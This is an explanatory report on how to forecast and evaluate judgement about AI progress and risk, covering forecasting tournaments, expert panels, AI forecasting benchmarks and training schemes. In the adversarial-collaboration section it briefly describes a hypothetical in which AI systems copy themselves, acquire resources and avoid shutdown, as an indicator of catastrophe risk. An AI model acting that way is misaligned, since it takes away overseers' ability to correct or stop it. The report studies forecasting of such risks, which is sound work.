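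A test of forecasting training would need a steady supply of questions about AI that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration, and recommends tournaments on milestones that come well before human-level AI. The test would also have to run for several years, because in a single year of rapid progress, a course that only told people to expect more from AI would appear to have improved their forecasting skill.

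## How can judgement about distant AI outcomes be tested?

Forecasters can check a prediction about a benchmark within a year or two, but they may not live to check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to score the forecast. Researchers have therefore tried several indirect tests, from which they have learned a good deal about why people disagree, but not yet who is right.

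### Why scores and prices stop working

People improve their calibration by seeing many results soon after they make their forecasts. A forecast about extinction produces at most one result, and even that would be weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.12%, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival an 80% chance and the second gave it 99.88%, so survival favours the second by odds of only 1.25 to 1. An observer who started undecided between them should then be 56% confident in the second.

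Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, have the further problem that people define it differently. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the same researchers gave 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question about a single milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

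Prediction markets work poorly for distant outcomes because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 4% a year, 58 cents grows to $1 in 14 years, so a contract certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth 58 cents today. A trader who is 90% sure that it will pay values it at 52 cents. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will therefore think traders are much less confident than they are.

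Many trades won't happen if the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds. The buyers of "yes" and "no" have to put up $1 between them. Someone who is 90% sure of "yes" will pay at most 52 cents for it, and someone who thinks "yes" has a 20% chance will pay at most 46 cents for "no". Together they offer 98 cents, so they can't trade even though they disagree by 70 percentage points. They would need to disagree by at least 73. An exchange could solve this by paying the market rate of interest on traders' stakes.

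Paying traders interest would not help a market on extinction, because people who bought "yes" could never collect. The price would therefore be close to zero however likely traders thought extinction was.

One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in 14 years if humanity still exists. In a bank at 4% interest, the $100 would grow to only $173, so the optimist could gain by lending to a pessimist who expects a 20% chance of extinction, who could promise up to $216 and still break even on average. But if the pessimist can borrow from a bank at the same rate, they would owe only $173 and have no reason to take the bet. A commenter on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, offered to bet up to $10,000 against AGI arriving soon. The commenter acknowledged that banks might offer better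 terms, and that the bet wouldn't work for people certain that doom or utopia would quickly follow.

### Four months of debate

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Four months of discussion did little to close the gap, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

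People may look for evidence that supports their existing views when there is little risk of a result proving them wrong. This could explain why the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. A simpler explanation is that they may think the danger will come only from systems much more powerful than today's, which would produce the same pattern of forecasts without any bias.

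The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks.

This was a weak test, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would be almost no evidence about which group to trust.

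### A longer argument between fewer people

Critics of the tournament suggested that participants had not engaged enough with the other side's arguments. To test this, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023.

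The 22 participants were 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups was wider than is usual between superforecasters and experts. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

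The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and raised their estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which would have happened without the project.

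When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, participants described their opponents' case much as the opponents did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they failed to converge.

The two sides were closer on some other questions than in their headline forecasts. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought there was an 88% chance. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives miserable.

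Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

These differences came from the groups' choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Calibration practice would not settle which comparison is right.

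### Questions that resolve sooner

The organisers also asked participants to look for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk must be if it didn't.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%. They think there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and that the risk would then be 28%. If x is the risk otherwise:

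20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x

This gives x = 15.7%. By the end of 2030, this person should have moved up to 28% or down to 15.7%, unless other news has changed their mind. If they are still at 20% and can't point to any such news, they haven't followed their own reasoning. The method can catch this kind of inconsistency, but it can't show whether 28% was a good estimate.

Here are some of the questions that the study judged most informative:

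| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
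| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The same finding | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

*Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row need not combine to give the group's overall estimate.*

The question about AI copying itself was the best one the project found for reducing disagreement between the two sides. The researchers calculated that its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

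Arithmetic partly explains small changes in risk estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the 0.1%.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their view at all if the AI safety researchers became less worried. These questions show whom each side trusts, but they don't identify what would change the minds of the superforecasters and researchers themselves.

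Several popular topics mattered little. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, and both said this would make little difference to their view of the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a Millennium Prize Problem as an example of AI progress that forecasters underestimated, since in the summer of 2026 they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Solving one probably counts as solving a novel maths problem. If so, both groups underestimated AI, but by their own account this should change their estimates of catastrophe very little.

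#### Milestones and scenarios

Milestones on the way to AGI can at least show who is right about the speed of progress. In spring 2026, members of the expert panel LEAP forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, so we should know the result long before anyone can settle the arguments about AGI.

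A milestone is evidence about the risk of catastrophe only if forecasters say beforehand what it would imply. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, if tests of its ability to do AI research gave various hypothetical results. For an earlier project on "conditional trees", the institute interviewed 24 people to collect near-term questions whose answers would be evidence about AI risk.

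LEAP's members have since made conditional forecasts on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' median estimates, under slow and rapid AI progress, of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

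| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

*The overall figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).*

These numbers can be roughly checked for consistency. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the 2050 row would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 row about 38%. Both rows refer to the same progress by 2030, so the two percentages should match. They could differ even if every expert was consistent, because these are group medians and progress could fall between the two scenarios. But an individual forecaster could use the same check on their own numbers without waiting until 2100.

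Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. A forecaster might think catastrophe more likely if the US government passes strict AI rules by 2030, because the rules would be a sign that something alarming had happened. That doesn't mean the rules would cause harm. Alexander explains this problem and notes that prediction markets have seldom tried conditional questions. The markets have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and such questions attract fewer customers than sport does.

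### Predicting other people's forecasts

Organisers can score a forecast about 2100 straight away by asking people to predict what others will say. This can work when people expect the others to be well informed and careful, because their best guess at the group's answer is then close to their best guess at the truth.

Scoring forecasters on how closely they match the group's median fails when someone thinks the group is wrong. A person who believes the risk is 20%, but expects the group's median to be 1%, will expect to score best by answering 1%. The score measures how well people know the group's opinion, which may have little to do with how well they understand AI.

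Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants most concerned about AI risk overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of it. This matters to anyone who relies on them to report what "most experts" think, but it doesn't show that their concern was misplaced.

Answers to such questions can also mislead readers. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 30% of a panel will say AI progress has been rapid. The forecaster may still think rapid progress is almost impossible, because the prediction is only about how the panel will vote. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error when it first reported a question of this type and then corrected it, as discussed in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

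### Grading the written reasoning

An explanation can be judged as soon as someone writes it. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better explanations go with more accurate forecasts. They had an AI language model check each of 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns, such as using statistics on past cases or oversimplifying a complex situation. They combined the results into a single score.

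| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| AI-graded score | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |

*The right-hand column covers people who explained their forecasts on at least ten questions in a season.*

A correlation of 0.19 means that the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts, so one explanation is a poor guide to whether a forecast will prove right. Several explanations from the same person are a much better guide, and that person's accuracy in the previous year is better still. The score was also better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. It worked almost as well on a separate set of forecasts made after the AI model's training data ended, so its performance didn't simply come from outcomes recorded in that data.

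Human readers' ratings of the explanations correlated with forecast accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the AI-graded score on the same forecasts. The readers strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A long, detailed argument about AI risk, on either side, may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Nobody knows whether the same patterns correlate with accuracy on questions about 2100, because the researchers could check their scores only against events that had already happened, most of them political or economic. One pattern they expected to correlate with accuracy was the use of base rates, but concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration argued that base rates are little help with a technology that has no close precedent. If those participants are right, a grader trained on ordinary questions would give them lower scores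 for sound reasoning. Grading is safer for filtering out careless forecasts than for choosing between careful people who disagree.

### How the expert panel has changed its mind

LEAP is due to run for three years and sometimes repeats a question, so researchers can see how the same people's views change. Its initial panel included about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public as well as experts. In the early surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

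The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
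|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

*Only people who answered both times.*

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and ended up slightly above where the experts had started. Most participants changed little, but after the same nine months of news, about 15% had gone up by more than one level and 11% had gone down by more than one.

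The Forecasting Research Institute published these results in June 2026 under a title about updated AI timelines, but it gave no earlier AGI date for comparison. The survey therefore shows that the panel now expects AI to matter more by 2040, but not whether it expects AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers did make such a shift a few years ago, when their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

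LEAP's own AGI question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. This rule gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology.

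The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% that the median date might suggest. Experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100, which works out at 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

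### Whom to trust

Superforecasters have shown on many questions that they can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events. Few AI specialists have been tested this way, and some may have entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, which would raise their average estimate of the risk above that of equally well-informed outsiders. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also distrusted predictions that rest on a long chain of theoretical steps, because an error at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

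Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023), written by a forecaster, argues that they are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

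The specialists' better record on AI progress settles only part of the argument about catastrophe. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The specialists' record counts against the sceptics' view that AI would take centuries to displace humans, but it is much less relevant to how governments and companies would respond to danger. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions by an AI specialist. The technical predictions mostly held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

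Specialists therefore deserve more weight on how fast AI will improve, and proven forecasters on how institutions will react. Much of the disagreement depends on whether very capable AI would develop dangerous goals, and neither group has a track record on that question.

Averaging 0.12% and 20% does not settle the disagreement, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the log odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.7%. Some decisions may not depend on which estimate is right. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

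## Do AI forecasting systems help people judge better?

By late 2026, AI systems could forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters, so a person who consults one can expect a better forecast. It is much less clear whether that person will forecast better later without the system. In an experiment published in November 2026, people who practised with an AI system became less overconfident but no better at telling which of their answers deserved confidence.

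### The ForecastBench comparison

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a program that searches for news and combines several forecasts. For example, the startup Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, looks up recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI notes that the test's questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices.

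In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind and the superforecasters' median forecast. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The general public's median forecast had fallen behind earlier, dropping from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd by October 2025.

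The superforecasters and the AI systems on ForecastBench answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Some AI systems have answered thousands of market questions since. To make the scores comparable, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score that market prices would have earned on the same questions from each forecaster's score. Brier scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market prices 0.100, so the superforecasters beat them by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market prices by 0.022 on the questions it answered.

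The institute converts these gaps to the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that always giving even odds scores 50% on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6% |
| Copying the market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3% |
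| Copying the price that forecasters were shown, ten days older | 70.9% |
| The institute's own basic models, shown the price | 68.1% |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5% |

The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. These questions therefore measure how much a forecaster can add to a crowd's estimate, and most add nothing. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The analysis describes this as losing to the price forecasters were shown, but it compares the entries with the price on the due date, which is more accurate and so harder to beat.

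With so many entries, one or two should beat the market by luck. Dominus argues that luck is a less likely explanation for Cassi's result, because the institute had named the system before the analysis began. But the institute named it because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, so luck could have contributed to both its selection and its result. The superforecasters' entry doesn't have this problem, because nobody picked it for its score on these questions.

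### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared constantly improving systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which the Good Judgment Project found to be more accurate, so the benchmark probably understates what they can do. The company also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend more on looking up statistics than on judgement.

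Another objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But copying can't explain the best result, Cassi's, because a system that always submitted the newest price would have scored 72.3%, about four points lower.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage was small. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

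The expert panel LEAP had forecast this contest in its fifth survey (Wave 5), which the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this is misleading, since many of them based their early dates on the benchmark's design. They pointed to its data-heavy questions, its old human baseline and the many systems entered, one of which was bound to get lucky eventually.

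The full report includes these doubts. The shorter summary does mention that people disagreed about what the milestone would mean, so the two accounts differ less than Good Judgment suggests. The forecasts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, since several systems had drawn level within five months of publication, although none had clearly won.

### People and bots on the same questions

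Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions each season. In spring 2026, it compared ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, with the ten best bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then combined each team's answers, using the median for yes/no questions.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
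|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*Zero means the teams did equally well.*

The bots had almost caught up with the Pros by 2026, and neither of that year's gaps is statistically significant. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but later results don't support that argument.

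*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining bots helped only when the bots were good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. On 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still running, they held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares the Cup to an exhibition match. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose AI system came third in the spring Cup.

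Both ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly score questions that resolve within months, so they provide very little evidence about forecasts for 2040 or 2100.

### An assistant for today's forecast

The best-known trial of an AI assistant for forecasters used models that are now far out of date. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from an AI model. Some people used GPT-4 Turbo told to follow superforecasters' methods. Others used the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A comparison group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

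People with either GPT-4 assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group. The deliberately biased assistant helped about as much as the good one. People may have used its facts and arguments while discounting its numbers, or thought longer about the question. But six questions are too few to be sure the two assistants were equally useful. When the researchers left out one question with unusual results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

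Since 2024, AI systems have caught up with top forecasters, so an employer might now ask what a person adds to an AI's forecast rather than whether AI can improve the person's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. People sometimes follow bad advice from AI and reject good advice.

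Berger and colleagues propose a method that keeps the judgements separate. A person and an AI system each decide yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When everyone's errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is:

Accuracy = h² + 2ah(1 − h)

Here h is the chance that each person is right and a is the chance that the AI is right. The table shows the results for people who are right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78% of the time.

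| AI alone | Person, AI and tie-breaker | Average number of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 87% | 1.34 |

When the AI system is right 80% of the time, the combination beats both the system alone and the three-person vote. At 90%, the combination does worse than the AI alone, because two people can outvote it when it is right. The combination works best when the AI is only slightly better than the people.

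Berger and colleagues tested the method on six sets of existing decisions, two of them about geopolitical forecasting. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The benefit shrinks when people and AI make the same mistakes, which is likely if both start from the same market price or news report. The method produces a yes-or-no answer, so a forecasting team that needs a probability would have to adapt it.

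### A tutor for later forecasts

An AI assistant can improve a user's forecast without improving the user's own judgement. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people judge better once they no longer have the AI's help. The researchers showed images of white blood cells to 300 online workers in the United States, who gave the probability that each image showed a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

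Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and after each one saw the prediction of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no feedback, with a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

All participants saw predictions from the same AI system, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays. The first showed the system's original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. The second showed probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match its accuracy, and over 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third showed only a label, "blast" or "non-blast".

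| Display | Display's own calibration error | People's calibration error, before and after | Cells people judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 → 0.041 | 70% → 74% |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062, little change | 69% → 72% |
| Label only | – | 0.067, little change | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, though they remained overconfident. The researchers' average slope estimates imply that when people gave a 90% chance of a blast, they were right about 65% of the time before seeing the display and about 77% of the time afterwards.

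All three groups got slightly better at recognising blasts, by similar amounts. If the cautious group had also learned which cells were hard to judge, their confidence should have varied more usefully from cell to cell. But after the researchers mathematically removed each person's general level of caution, the remaining variation had barely increased, and no more than among people who had seen only labels. As in most of the earlier calibration exercises, people had learned to lower their confidence overall.

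This explains why they learned nothing from the better-calibrated display. A system that is right 94% of the time should usually be very confident, but a novice who is right 70% of the time should not copy that confidence. The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which working with AI moved people's confidence towards the AI's and made the overconfident majority worse calibrated.

An adviser may therefore have to understate its confidence to train people well, while an assistant may need to overstate it. The researchers cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system exaggerated its confidence, because they were more willing to follow it. To avoid misleading anyone, they suggest keeping the honest probability available and labelling any version adjusted for teaching.

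The right adjustment also depends on the learner, since a cautious tutor would probably harm people who are already too cautious, like the Canadian intelligence analysts. The experiment tested novices on one visual task in a single session, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to forecasting. It also had no group that only read a warning about overconfidence. Friedman's warning took officials two minutes, while the whole experiment took participants about 48 minutes, so a tutor that teaches only caution may not be worth the time.

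### What people still have to judge

Someone who consults a good system still has to decide when to overrule it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites evidence that better-calibrated people rely on AI more selectively and gain more from it, especially if they start with little skill at the task. Suppose a system is right in 80% of its disagreements with an analyst. An analyst who feels 95% sure each time will always overrule it and be wrong four times out of five. Here too, training could help even if it only taught people to be more cautious.

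The systems also make mistakes that a trained reader could catch. According to de Neufville, they can't open some web pages that people can, and they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning. De Neufville expects these faults to shrink and thinks the harder problem is using the forecasts. A minister can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would change that.

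People also have to choose the questions. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision makers and argues that forecasting can otherwise become "a parlor game". The questions that matter most to policy are often conditional, such as what would happen to AI accidents if a government required safety testing. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

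The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one choice and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real election or law.

AI forecasting systems are particularly weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that they have underestimated AI progress every year, as have top human forecasters, though some experts don't think there is anything unusual to explain. The bots' instructions may be one cause. Metaculus tells its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most political questions, but it could lead a bot to underestimate the next AI model.

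## How could AI researchers and policy staff put these tools to use?

A team of twenty could run its own forecasting tournament on AI, which would take each person about 27 hours a year. The results would show whether the team is badly overconfident, but they probably couldn't prove that training had made anyone more accurate. Governments have run much larger schemes, and have found it harder to persuade decision makers to use forecasts than to get people to make them.

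### What governments and companies have tried

In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament meant to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies estimating, for example, how likely China was to invade Taiwan by a certain date. In the first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, an average of about eight each, which is too few for most of them to learn much about their own calibration.

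Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. That month INFER (2023), a similar American programme, announced that the two would ask identical questions about science and technology and compare the answers. The Cabinet Office (2024) later advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software, so the British government evidently still wanted such forecasts. No public evaluation seems to show whether the forecasts have changed any decisions.

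The American programme has closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022 and moved in 2024 to the research organisation RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its archive holds 298 scored questions and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. There is no explanation in the archive of why RAND ended the programme.

*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes how researchers used crowd forecasts. One group studying China's chip industry asked the crowd about China's ability to make advanced lithography tools, which print circuits on chips. The group compared the answers with those of RAND's own analysts to help it propose US policy on AI. The overview lists several projects like this but no decision that a forecast changed. RAND also picked 50 forecasters for their accuracy, and they beat the wider crowd throughout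 2024. RAND hired six of them to work alongside and train its analysts.

Training for officials and researchers is usually short. Friedman, for example, tested a two-minute warning at military colleges. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim recalls starting with a calibration workshop, with questions such as how many cows there are in the world. Heim then joined Foretell and met with a group every two weeks to make forecasts.

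Less is publicly known about forecasting inside AI companies. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, names Google and the streaming company Twitch as businesses that forecast their own projects and competitors. The leading AI companies have not published scored records of their staff's forecasts about AI. Such records would be valuable because these staff see new models months before anyone else.

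### Why schemes lapse or go unread

Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames bureaucracy for the failure of earlier crowd forecasting schemes in US intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* mostly blames internal politics, and advises agencies to present crowd forecasts as an addition to ordinary analysis rather than a replacement. Analysts might resist crowd forecasts because an analyst who calls an event likely when the crowd gives it 35% has to explain the difference to a superior.

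Funding may also have been a factor in the American case. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says that INFER started with seed funding from Open Philanthropy. A host institution can easily drop a programme it never paid for itself, though nobody has said that this happened here.

Even a well-funded scheme can produce forecasts that don't help anyone decide. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests giving policymakers a simple way to request forecasts, training senior leaders to interpret them and later reviewing how the forecasts affected decisions. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence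 Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want forecasting to fit the structured methods that analysts already use.

A small team can apply most of this advice by having the organiser write down, before asking each question, who will use the answer and what they might do differently. If nobody would use the answer, the question is only practice. Some practice questions are worth having, but the team's manager will stop supporting a tournament made up entirely of them as soon as the team gets busy.

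### A year's programme for twenty people

The organiser first recruits forty volunteers and picks twenty at random for the programme. The other twenty take the same tests at the beginning and end, and can join the following year.

| When | Activity | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| January | Baseline test: 100 true/false statements and 20 ranges about AI and AI policy | 2 |
| January | Instruction | 1 |
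| February to October | Four new questions each month | 18 |
| May, August, November | Reviews of resolved questions | 3 |
| November | Final test: new statements and ranges, plus 20 forecasts | 3 |

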